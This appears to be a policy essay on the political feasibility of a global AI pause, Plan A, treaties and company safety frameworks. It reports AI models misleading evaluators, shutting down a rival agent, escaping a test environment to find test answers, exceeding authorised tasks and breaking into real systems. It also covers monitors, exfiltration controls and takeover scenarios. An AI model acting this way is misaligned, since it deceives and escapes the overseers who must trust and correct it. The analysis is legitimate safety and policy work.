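In another LessWrong discussion from 2026, a participant compared a global pause with abolishing America's electoral college. Congress and the states could abolish it, but someone who wants that shouldn't count on it. On this view, the chances of a pause depend on what each government would prefer if it understood its options. Some would gladly stop as long as the others did, which game theorists call a stag hunt. Others would like everybody to stop but would be tempted to cheat, and a treaty that made secret cheating impossible could satisfy them. A government that would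 rather race whatever its rivals do has no interest in a treaty.

The participant guessed that the US government belongs to this last group, but admitted that its many competing voices make its position hard to judge. Supporters of a halt would have to make it want a treaty enough to spend heavily on bringing in other reluctant governments, and voters might not reward that. The participant described hostility to AI as widespread but shallow, since AI doesn't appear when Gallup asks Americans for the country's most important problems, and expected voters to punish a politician who damaged the economy or risked a war to stop AI. Another participant asked whether anyone had properly worked out the case that a pause is infeasible. The answer was that there was no "rock solid case", only a judgement that a pause is probably infeasible for now.

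Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the institute GovAI, gives another reason to think a US slowdown is unlikely. People in Washington told Qian that a bigger lead over China would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but none could say how big it had to be. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* concludes that their implicit answer is "the larger, the better". A condition like that can postpone a slowdown forever. Qian also thinks badly informed claims about Chinese strength add to the anxiety about China, so better information might ease it a little.

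How much the odds should count depends partly on how much time is left. Two AI researchers disagreed about the time left in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel (2026) published on 27 November. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind thinks it is too early to pause. He sees about a 20% chance that a runaway acceleration of AI research will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of such an acceleration by then above 50%. He said that unless somebody substantially slows the AI companies, people will probably lose control within a couple of years.

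If Erdil is right, campaigners can do easier things now and press for a treaty when more people see the need. Patel headed the episode with the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." But if Kokotajlo is right, waiting for people to understand could use up all the remaining time. His forecast is also a problem for a treaty campaign, because it leaves only a year or two to improve the odds.

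The two agreed on more than Patel had expected. Both thought that society needs a sensible plan, and that America should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary. Someone who thinks a treaty is very unlikely could still accept this advice, because it takes less effort than negotiating a treaty and avoids making one harder to get.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of disaster at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can, and urged them to pause work on better frontier algorithms until safety and security catch up.

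### Odds that change within a year

Anyone who ranked measures by their political odds in spring 2026 would have needed to redo the ranking by winter. In June the US government made Anthropic withdraw its Claude Fable model for a few weeks. Liron Shapira, who hosts a show about AI catastrophe, thought officials had acted for bad reasons and "like a clown show". But he explained in *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable* that he was glad because nobody could now say the government was incapable of stopping an AI company.

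In September a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His announcement had drawn 170 million views when Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) appeared a few days later. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10%. Guests on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* described how a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face and anger about data centres had united people as politically distant as Bernie Sanders and Tucker Carlson. Donald Trump dismissed the whole thing as a conspiracy. Two months later, after meeting Xi Jinping, he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The same week *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival,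 as jacquesthibs (2026) recounts in *Trump on superintelligence*.

Ranking proposals by their political odds can also influence those odds. If everyone who wants a halt works on something else because a halt looks hopeless, officials will hear little demand for one, and it will keep looking hopeless.

Supporters of ranking by odds can accept all this. They would use the latest odds and credit a campaign with whatever change it could reasonably expect to cause. They can add that much of the shift in 2026 came from shocks that no treaty campaigner had planned, and that it stopped well short of a halt. *Qiushi* didn't call for slowing down, and joint guardrails could mean almost anything. Coxon's resignation is harder for them to explain away, since he meant it as a warning and it reached an enormous audience.

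### Easy measures that change little

A ranking by odds can also favour measures that governments and companies accept because those measures require so little of them. *defeatism on ai regulation is counter productive* lists laws that the European Union, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have passed, and this rightly answers people who think AI regulation is impossible. But passing those laws did not require any of these governments to stop its own companies from building more capable AI.

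Voluntary restraint is easier still, because it needs no law. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for safety and security work, which it said came at "a real competitive cost". Yet *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the company released its Astra model even though outside testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. OpenAI's rules also allow it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar ones. The longer testing periods that ChinaTalk considered delay a model's release but don't slow the growth of capabilities, so they would do little about a system that escaped control inside the company that built it.

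At the extreme, the measure with the best political odds is whatever companies are already doing. The blogger Scott Alexander supports campaigning for a global pause, but he objects to campaigners who mainly urge AI companies to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA. He wants to leave room for a fallback in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI first, then use their lead to make it safer before they release it. Vitalik Buterin replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to racing to beat the bad guys. Mowshowitz argues in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

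The formula multiplies a measure's odds of passing by its effect, so a useless measure scores close to zero however easily it passes, and a campaigner gets no credit for a measure that would happen anyway. This is correct in principle, but effects are harder to estimate than odds, which lobbyists can judge by counting votes. Nobody can count how many lives an audit law will save, and a campaign that has just won a law has a strong incentive to overestimate what it does, so mistakes are likely to favour measures that pass easily.

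A better defence is that easy measures can improve the odds of harder ones. The LessWrong participant who doubted that Washington would pay for a treaty hoped that governments would first slow development somewhat and build systems for tracking chips, then move to a real pause as AI grew more powerful. A weakly enforced ban introduced too early might drive the work into secret American and Chinese programmes and make a strong ban harder to get later. Another participant thought this order was backwards, because stopping early is the way to avoid running out of time.

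One company could also test the odds by pausing on its own. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that the company stop training more capable models, move its staff to safety and product work, and resume if its rivals don't follow. If the attempt failed, the company would lose some of its lead, but the attempt would show how rivals respond to a real offer. Irving admits that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence, so persuading one to make this conditional promise may be no easier than persuading it simply to pause.

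## The case for preparing a halt without relying on one

Governments could build the means to stop AI development without first agreeing to stop it. They would find out where the chips are, develop ways to check each other's data centres, and decide in advance what would trigger a halt. Meanwhile, researchers would keep trying to make AI safe in case no halt ever comes. Supporters accept that a halt isn't achievable today, but they think the politics could change very quickly, perhaps after an accident, and that nobody would then have time to design one from scratch.

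### Building the brakes

Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026). He starts from the fact that safety research takes time. At each stage, people need long enough to make sure that the next, more capable systems won't escape their control. AI may do much of that research, but it will need time too. Some opponents of restraint admit that only a slowdown would save humanity in some realistic scenarios. Carlsmith says their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in those scenarios.

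The charge works against people who refuse even to prepare. It is weaker against someone who thinks restraint would cause a disaster, such as a dictatorship armed with AI. He concedes in a footnote that the two kinds of scenario have to be weighed against each other. So he mainly recommends creating the option to stop, which he calls "building the brakes", and stopping if the evidence shows that safety requires it.

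Carlsmith first asks whether stopping would be wise in an ideal world, where restraint bound everyone, had no side effects, and ended as soon as it stopped being worthwhile. Delay would still have a downside, because safe superintelligence might cure diseases and protect people from other threats. He puts the average person's risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year's delay would be worth it if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on whose interests count. A year that cut the risk from 20% to 18% would easily pass this test, but one that cut it from 1% to 0.95% would fail. He expects the first few years of a pause to pass, but perhaps not later decades, and he criticises advocates who would demand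 something close to proof of safety before lifting a halt.

In practice, some AI development would continue despite a halt. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that governments can regulate their own companies, but much less hopeful that rivals can restrain each other, largely because better algorithms reduce the computing power a secret project needs. If the leading developers paused while algorithms kept improving at their recent rate, a secret project with a tenth of their computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a pause, since fewer people would be experimenting on fewer chips, but secret research is much harder to detect than a data centre. It would also be hard to decide when work could safely resume, because American companies would have to show their methods to inspectors who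 might pass them to China. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could hold dangerous AI back for at least a few years, but doubts that it could do so for decades.

He also thinks people dismiss political will too easily because they assume governments will only ever do what they are willing to do now. As AI disrupts more lives and evidence of danger grows, leaders may accept measures they currently refuse. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, who point out that the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. Governments can act on that scale once they are convinced. But America entered that war only after Japan bombed Pearl Harbor, and a country that loses control of a superintelligence may not get a chance to respond.

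Even so, Carlsmith doesn't tell safety researchers to drop their work and campaign for a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares think today's researchers aren't clever enough to solve alignment, and they would use a long halt to produce people who are. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade, and he wouldn't count on a halt lasting that long. If a halt lasts only three years, somebody has to use those years well, and if no halt comes at all, technical work may be all there is. He admits that his argument won't persuade someone who is sure that only a ban lasting decades can save humanity, but he doesn't think anyone should be that sure.

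### Plan A, from counting chips to superintelligence

Carlsmith describes what the brakes should do but doesn't design them. The most detailed design so far is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. It is a year-by-year story in which the American government makes wise decisions and every other government follows its own interests. The project's announcement post, *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction, and "the least bad plan we currently know of".

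In the story, American leaders become alarmed in the late 2020s as AI comes close to automating AI research. They believe China would catch up if the US slowed down alone, so they offer China a deal in 2029. China accepts because it shares some of their fears and would welcome a tie in a race it is losing. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains how the deal works in *Introducing Plan A*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

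The two governments start by taking joint control of new chips. They order the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. They then trace existing chips, using sales records for those outside the biggest data centres. The paper estimates that this would locate 98.5% of all chips.

Those chips go into licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each country's auditors can see what the other is doing. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo adds that all new training stops for about six months while engineers install the monitoring equipment. Older data centres can keep serving customers but can no longer train large models. He estimates the first equipment will cost single-digit billions of dollars. Companies must also publish their research, including how they train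 their models, so that outsiders can spot dangerous methods. Each government regulates its own companies, watches the other's, and complains or threatens when it sees something alarming, with no world regulator above them.

Existing companies then resume training under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise together from the early 2030s. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI has reached about the level of the best human experts. Because these systems may not be trustworthy, guards search everyone who leaves the data centres, other AI systems watch for suspicious behaviour, and the network connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Huge numbers of the expert systems work on alignment in the data centres. Development continues to superintelligence once people are convinced that the problem is solved, perhaps around 2040, but the pause can go on indefinitely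 if they aren't.

This plan is a managed slowdown with two pauses, but economic change would still be fast. Under its projections, the economy would double roughly every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by 2036 or 2037.

### Why the authors would not simply stop

The AI Futures Project calls an indefinite halt Plan S, for "shut it all down", and conceded in an online discussion that this plan "might even be better than Plan A". The group's main objection is that a halt wouldn't last. Alexander points to the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades before expiring in 2026, and to the nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years. If a halt collapsed after twenty years and nobody had used the time to make AI safe, the race would resume where it left off.

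They also worry about the 1.5% of chips that inspectors would miss. They calculate that a country using its hidden share to build the most dangerous AI it could would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Monitored projects can stay ahead of a hidden one during a slowdown, but the hidden project would gain on everyone during a full stop. However, *Additional research for Plan A* expresses considerable uncertainty about secret projects. Better chips and algorithms would also gradually make dangerous projects too small for inspectors to find. Meanwhile, people would go without the cures and wealth that AI might bring.

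These are good reasons for a halt to have an exit, but they don't obviously require capabilities to rise in the meantime. Researchers could study existing models throughout a halt. Kokotajlo answers that human researchers working alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade, so they need help from AI as capable as the best of them.

In Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Nate Soares calls the plan the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he expects humans and AI working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He hopes the attempt would turn up evidence alarming enough to make world leaders switch to a shutdown. Kokotajlo shares some of this fear. He told 80,000 Hours that his biggest worry is regulators approving a dangerous system by mistake, and that anyone who is really afraid of this should prefer Plan S.

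Another critic, in the AI Futures Project's online discussion, argues that controlling data centres won't stop somebody from publishing a far more efficient algorithm. The critic would instead restrict what researchers can tell each other, whereas Plan A does nearly the opposite by making companies publish. The project replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but it was open to stricter rules if there were enough political will.

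Kokotajlo would move towards Plan S if he became convinced that international deals can stay stable for decades. His preference therefore depends partly on a political forecast, and he told 80,000 Hours, "I don't think anybody really knows what's going to be politically feasible". He said people in Washington know what is possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible in a few years. That uncertainty counts equally against ruling out Plan A and ruling out Plan S.

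### A stockpile that could make failure worse

Plan A restrains research on algorithms but lets the world keep building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes what could happen if the deal then broke down. Under the plan, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase would make runaway AI research about five times faster, so it would be about 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. A leap to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

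The proposed safeguard is to make the new data centres easy to destroy. America would build its own in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, each within the other's reach, and the chips would stop working unless the rival kept sending them permission to continue. Forethought doubts that anyone would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects retaliation. Here, the same expectation would discourage a country from punishing a rival that cheated, since it would lose its own data centres in return. It would also have to destroy the rival's robots and chip factories, which by then would make up most of the economy.

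Kokotajlo concedes that governments might hold back if the cheat's project looked probably safe, but he argues that the world would still be better off than today because it would have had several extra years to study the problem. Forethought would rather ban new data centres and let software improve slowly. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, though he notes that nobody can uninvent an algorithm.

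How much the stockpile matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the plan. If the plan fails, it makes things little worse by the lights of someone who thinks an ordinary race is 99% likely to kill everyone, but it could make them much worse for someone who puts the risk at 10%. Preparation is therefore not always the cautious choice, even for people who agree that superintelligence is coming.

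### Promising now to stop later

Many critics don't agree that superintelligence is coming soon. In Mowshowitz's survey, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says the plan seems very implausible to someone who doesn't think superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. Ramez Naam, who favours outside audits of AI companies, calls the plan's controls on computing a recipe for authoritarianism. Maxwell Tabarrok asks what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Anthropic's 2026 model Mythos safe, and says safety has so far improved alongside capability. His question is a good challenge to an immediate halt but a weaker one to Plan A, which gives researchers expert-level systems to study before the long pause.

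Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doesn't know which side is right about the pace of AI. He suggests that both sides agree in advance on a set of triggers, such as unemployment above 25% or a super-pandemic, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occur. People who think the danger is overblown could accept this because they expect the triggers never to occur. Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory, but he asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honour it, when people have already crossed so many supposed red lines.

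A treaty could prepare for a halt by creating institutions to decide when one is needed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty that the United States and China would both have to join. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computation would have to submit to audits. Government AI safety institutes would examine the model at intervals during development, and if they judged the risk unacceptable, the country would have to pause the project. Other auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report their customers' computing use. Earlier proposals put the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes set it.

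Governments should find this treaty easier to sign than a halt, because they can hope that the institutes will never order a pause. But the treaty depends on the quality of the audits, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe. Institutes that insisted on being convinced of a system's safety might have to stop every advanced project, turning the treaty into a halt. Lenient ones might approve a system that behaved well only during testing. Scholefield and colleagues discuss making a pause order persuasive by starting from evidence that no politician could ignore and designing tests that could produce it. An example would be a randomised trial of whether AI helps untrained people make biological weapons. Such a trial would be less useful for loss of control, since nobody can safely stage a real takeover attempt by a superintelligence.

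### A floor for other plans, and a plan for a crisis

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports individual estimates of 3–15%. He also reports the authors' estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Even if the chance of adoption is 20%, the chance that governments adopt the deal and keep it in good order for a decade is only about one in ten.

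Alexander gives two reasons for publishing Plan A anyway. One came from Kokotajlo, who told him that the plan is meant as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes to ban data centres, or to scrap safety rules to compete with China, voters can ask where that would lead and whether the result would be as good as Plan A. If it wouldn't, they should demand something better. Many proposals would fail this test because their supporters have never said what outcome they expect. But the test doesn't account for a proposal's odds of passing, so a modest measure could fail it and still deserve support.

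His other reason comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who said that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then shapes what follows. Mowshowitz recalls that during Covid, governments closed most of public life and handed out trillions in cash, measures that had seemed impossible until the alternative looked worse. He thinks more planning in January and February 2020 would have been extremely valuable, even though almost everyone would have dismissed it. But each government could take those steps alone, whereas Plan A needs two rivals to react to a crisis in compatible ways.

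A crisis could also help a plan that competes with a halt. In 2025 Alexander himself predicted that AI becoming very good at hacking would be bad for people who want a pause, because officials would refuse to let China's automated hackers get ahead. Supporters of an American national project to win the race could have their plan ready just as early.

Dave Friedman, the newsletter writer and critic who reported the authors' odds, complains that they describe in detail how the plan would work but assume the political change needed to start it. He argues that a frightened president couldn't quickly reorganise privately owned data centres, because Congress, the courts and the states all have a say. The Chinese state is good at directing industry, he says, but badly suited to letting foreigners audit sites linked to its military. Friedman would begin with crisis hotlines, shared tests for a few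 catastrophic abilities and limited inspections, and would treat Plan A as a distant endpoint. That is close to the gradual path in MIRI's summary, although MIRI wants the path to end in a halt.

### Preparing before the alarm

Some preparation needs hardly any political support. Engineers can design monitoring devices now, donors can pay for prototypes, and Kokotajlo thinks companies would invest if governments hinted that they might require the equipment. According to Friedman, the plan's own assessment of verification shows core work that is behind schedule or that nobody has started.

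Other steps need laws. Kokotajlo wants governments to track chips, hire their own AI experts and protect whistleblowers. He would also limit research budgets, for example by requiring companies to devote 80% of their computing power to customers and 20% to research. He told 80,000 Hours that some researchers at the companies are interested in such a limit and that it is more feasible than Washington expects. But it would slow AI development immediately, so companies that oppose a slowdown would probably oppose it too.

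Even without new equipment, America and China could send people to every data centre to confirm that the chips were off. Kokotajlo says they could do this today. But they would lose everything those chips were doing for customers. Much of the value of preparing is that frightened leaders would have less to give up. Kokotajlo also now wishes the story had shown America regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same, since China would take the offer more seriously from a country that had already made some sacrifices.

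Preparing a halt helps only if the warning comes early enough. The AI Futures Project has run about a hundred exercises in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. In many of them, leaders let the race continue until something frightening happened, such as an AI escaping from its data centre. They then cooperated to shut everything down, but "usually too late", as Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours. Three or four games ended with most of the world's data centres off, a secret government project still running on smuggled chips, and a rogue AI moving from one set of laptops to another. The players mostly started from the project's own story about how AI will develop, so the results are weak evidence about real governments. But they illustrate how a halt could win political support too late to work.

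About ten other games began with America and China already interested in a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average. In roughly two of them, governments limited computing power without learning what companies were doing with it, and safety research made little progress. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over.

There may be no clear warning. Kokotajlo points out that a capable AI with goals of its own would have reason to hide them until hiding no longer mattered. His short timeline is also a problem for the plan, because the story's deal begins in 2029 and he gives about even odds that AI will have fully automated AI research before then.

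Scholefield and colleagues accept that people may respond only to harm they have already seen. They therefore propose requiring companies to report incidents, so that small failures could build support before a large one. In one such failure, the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment, apparently to look for the answers to its test. Kokotajlo said this was worse than anything he had expected so soon, but no government responded by halting AI development.

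## What an alternative would have to show

People who call a halt politically impossible usually favour an alternative, such as company safety rules, a lead over China or better defences. Their objection is strongest if that alternative would prevent the same catastrophe. If it wouldn't, they have shown only that the world is in trouble, because the danger remains whether nobody adopts a halt or the alternative fails.

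### Five tests

Before political difficulty can count decisively against a halt, its critics need an alternative that passes these tests:

1. It lowers the same risk by a comparable amount.
2. It works in time.
3. Governments or companies would adopt it and keep to it.
4. It doesn't secretly depend on the measure it replaces.
5. If it fails, somebody will notice while correction is still possible.

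A measure can fall short because it removes little risk, takes effect late or doesn't last. A rival that is twice as likely to be adopted can be comparable even if it removes half as much risk, but it has to reduce the same risk. An audit law, for example, might prevent a lot of fraud but do nothing to stop people losing control of a superintelligence.

Hidden dependence matters because two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone. If a company's safety plan works only when its competitors also slow down, the plan's chance of success can't exceed the chance that they do, however easily the company could adopt its own part.

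Noticing failure matters more with AI than with an ordinary danger because loss of control may be permanent, whereas a city whose flood barrier fails can build a better one. If a measure fails unnoticed, people also lose time in which they could have turned to a halt.

A halt doesn't pass every test either. Governments won't adopt one today, and even a signed agreement might not last or catch every cheat. Plan A gives its agreement only about even odds of surviving a decade in good order. In the discussion under Mowshowitz's survey of reactions to the plan, a participant who appears to speak for the plan gave a secret project about a 10% chance of reaching AI better than the top human experts before 2040 without being detected. Those estimates are for a managed slowdown, and a full halt might do better or worse. An alternative has to do better than a halt probably would in practice, which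 is easier than beating a perfect halt.

### How much a substitute has to gain

Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, estimated in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) how the chance of an AI takeover changes with how hard the world tries to avoid it. He put the chance at about 45% with little effort, where perhaps ten people inside each company try to put safety measures in place, and at about 7% under a strong international agreement that slows development.

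The agreement would therefore cut risk by 38 percentage points. A campaign that made it 5 points more likely would cut risk by 5% of 38, or 1.9 points. If the same people could put the same effort into an alternative that was sure to cut risk by 2 points, they should choose the alternative.

Greenblatt has since become less hopeful about agreements. In his later estimates, made for Plan A, the risk with little effort is still about 45%, but the risk under the agreement rises to about 19%.

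| | Original estimates | Revised estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover risk with little effort | 45% | 45% |
| Takeover risk under a strong agreement | 7% | 19% |
| Risk the agreement removes | 38 points | 26 points |
| Gain from making it 5 points more likely | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |
| Extra likelihood needed to match a sure gain of 2 points | 5.3 points | 7.7 points |

The revision strengthens the case for alternatives. An alternative certain to gain 1.5 points would have been worse than the treaty campaign under the original estimates, but is better under the revised ones.

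The original comparison is very close. Suppose there were a 10% chance of an agreement being reached without the campaign, and that such an agreement would make the alternative unnecessary. The alternative would then help only in the other 90% of cases, so its 2 points would fall to 1.8 and the campaign would come out ahead. Under the revised estimates, the alternative would still be well ahead.

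If the alternative doesn't reduce risk, any increase in the chance of an agreement is better, as long as pursuing one does no harm. By the revised figures, making an agreement one percentage point more likely reduces risk by about a quarter of a point. A campaign that achieved this but provoked enough opposition to add half a point of risk would do more harm than good.

Very few alternatives are certain to achieve anything, so their benefits, like a treaty's, must be discounted for the chance of failure. A safety technique with a one in four chance of working would have to remove 8 points of risk when it worked to remove 2 points on average. Campaigners who multiply a treaty's benefits by its poor odds but count a research programme as if it had already succeeded are comparing the two unfairly.

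The result also depends heavily on how dangerous someone thinks AI is. For a person who put the risk at 95% without an agreement and 15% with one, the same five-point rise would reduce the risk by 4 points. For someone who put it at 5% and 3%, the reduction would be only a tenth of a point. These two could agree about the politics in Washington and Beijing and still disagree about whether to campaign. Greenblatt came second out of 413 entries in a 2025 contest to forecast AI progress, according to Mowshowitz, but nobody has a record of forecasting AI takeovers. His figures are also for an agreement that lets development continue, and MIRI would expect a halt to remove more of the risk.

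### Company safeguards and automated safety research

The leading AI companies already have safety frameworks, under which they test new models for dangerous abilities and tighten their safeguards as those abilities grow. Because nobody expects today's safeguards to contain a superintelligence, supporters of this approach also propose automated safety research, in which researchers use current AI systems to make the next generation safer, then use that generation to do the same for the one after it.

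In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) calls the use of AI in alignment research perhaps the most important reason for optimism. Near-future systems might be clever enough to have useful ideas about alignment and still safe enough to work with. Cheap, fast models could check the more capable systems' memories, outputs and emails for signs of malice.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any AI able to solve alignment on its own would already be too clever and dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which of its proposals are right. They also expect methods that work on weak systems to fail on the first one able to kill everyone, much as tests on Earth can't guarantee that a spacecraft will survive near Mars. Kraus answers that they never explain why the two kinds of system should differ so sharply. If abilities grow gradually, each generation should provide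 some evidence about the next. That answer is reasonable, but even Anthropic, which relies on gradual progress, doesn't rule out a jump. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its analysis.

Some supporters have worked out what a careful company should do. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* describes an imaginary developer called Magma, whose only objective is to minimise the risk of a takeover by AI or by people, even if that requires dangerous actions. *Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap* assumes that a responsible company is in the lead and will make very large sacrifices to reduce the risk, such as slowing down for several months. A careful company could follow either plan, but neither makes it likely that the leading company will be careful.

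*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* criticizes Google's plan on similar grounds, listing eight conditions that must all hold. If each had a 90% chance and they were independent, the plan would succeed only 43% of the time. The essay acknowledges some flexibility, since the condition on the AI that helps with alignment would be met if that AI were aligned, if its misalignment were easy to spot, or if the plan worked without its being aligned.

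#### What the safeguards have achieved

In July 2025 two nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, rated AI companies' preparations for catastrophic risks. Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) reports that the institute found none had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for controlling increasingly powerful systems. Anthropic ranked highest in both ratings, with a C+ from the institute and 35 out of 100 from SaferAI.

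Anthropic has since published much more about its risks. In its August report, the company argues that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that its tests are unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and that if they did, monitoring would probably stop much of the harm. It also raised its rating of misalignment risk in the report from "very low" to "low". According to the Japanese technology site ITmedia, this was partly because of how Claude Mythos 5 behaved in extreme tests. The model misled evaluators about the quality of its work, and in one experiment with several competing AI agents, it shut down a rival.

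METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, then checked the company's reasoning. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low. But they based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

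This is poor evidence that company safeguards could replace a halt. If the models are safe mainly because they can't do much, that safety will disappear as they improve, and Anthropic's business is to improve them. The review was fairly light and used only the company's internal version of the report, so Anthropic may have better evidence than METR saw. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

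#### Whether they would work in time

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year earlier, largely with help from AI. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* points out that Amodei published his call for a slower pace while METR was doing this work. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

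AI could speed up safety research, as supporters of automating it expect, but they need it to do so at least as much as it speeds up everything else. Christiano's 2026 lectures, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, give a reason to doubt that it will. Developers who penalise a model for cheating sometimes teach it to cheat more cleverly, and Christiano thinks none of the available fixes is reliable yet. Faster research would help if it found a better fix, but much less if it produced a thousand techniques that seemed to work, because people would still have to find out which ones did.

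#### Whether companies would keep to them

Frameworks easily pass the test of adoption, since companies have already written them, but keeping to them is harder. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Version 3, issued in 2026, dropped that commitment, according to a list of complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety or security, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Those decisions are real, but they were the present management's choices and don't bind anyone to repeat them.

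OpenAI has provided better evidence of restraint. In September 2026 Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up a launch in the middle of a race because of a test result, so its tests can catch some problems and its managers will sometimes act on them. But a company can reject one model and still reach superintelligence at nearly the same time, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

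David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned because he thought the industry wasn't being nearly careful enough. He wrote that people need to look beyond particular rules or new laws to the companies' culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz adds that determined people can game any set of rules, so rules are hopeless without a strong safety culture. That argument also applies to treaties, but a treaty would at least add inspectors who don't work for the companies.

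#### What they leave to other companies

Anthropic's framework also depends on other developers. It separates what the company will do alone from what it would like the law to require of everyone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reasons that if the rules for everyone describe what it would take to keep AI safe, anything less is presumably not enough, and Anthropic hasn't committed to following those rules on its own. Somebody would therefore have to make its competitors, including those in China, accept the rules. That might be easier than agreeing on a halt, but it is still a political problem, and frameworks appealed to people partly because they seemed to avoid politics.

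#### Whether anyone would notice them failing

A failure can stay hidden for months, as one did at Anthropic. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found three of the break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, which happened in January and was discovered only in August, when staff were gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

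The company looked hard, published what it found and told the victims, and people could still correct the mistake after seven months. But these were ordinary break-ins by models that weren't trying to avoid detection. A system that tried to hide might go undetected for longer, and seven months is a long time for a company now progressing twice as fast.

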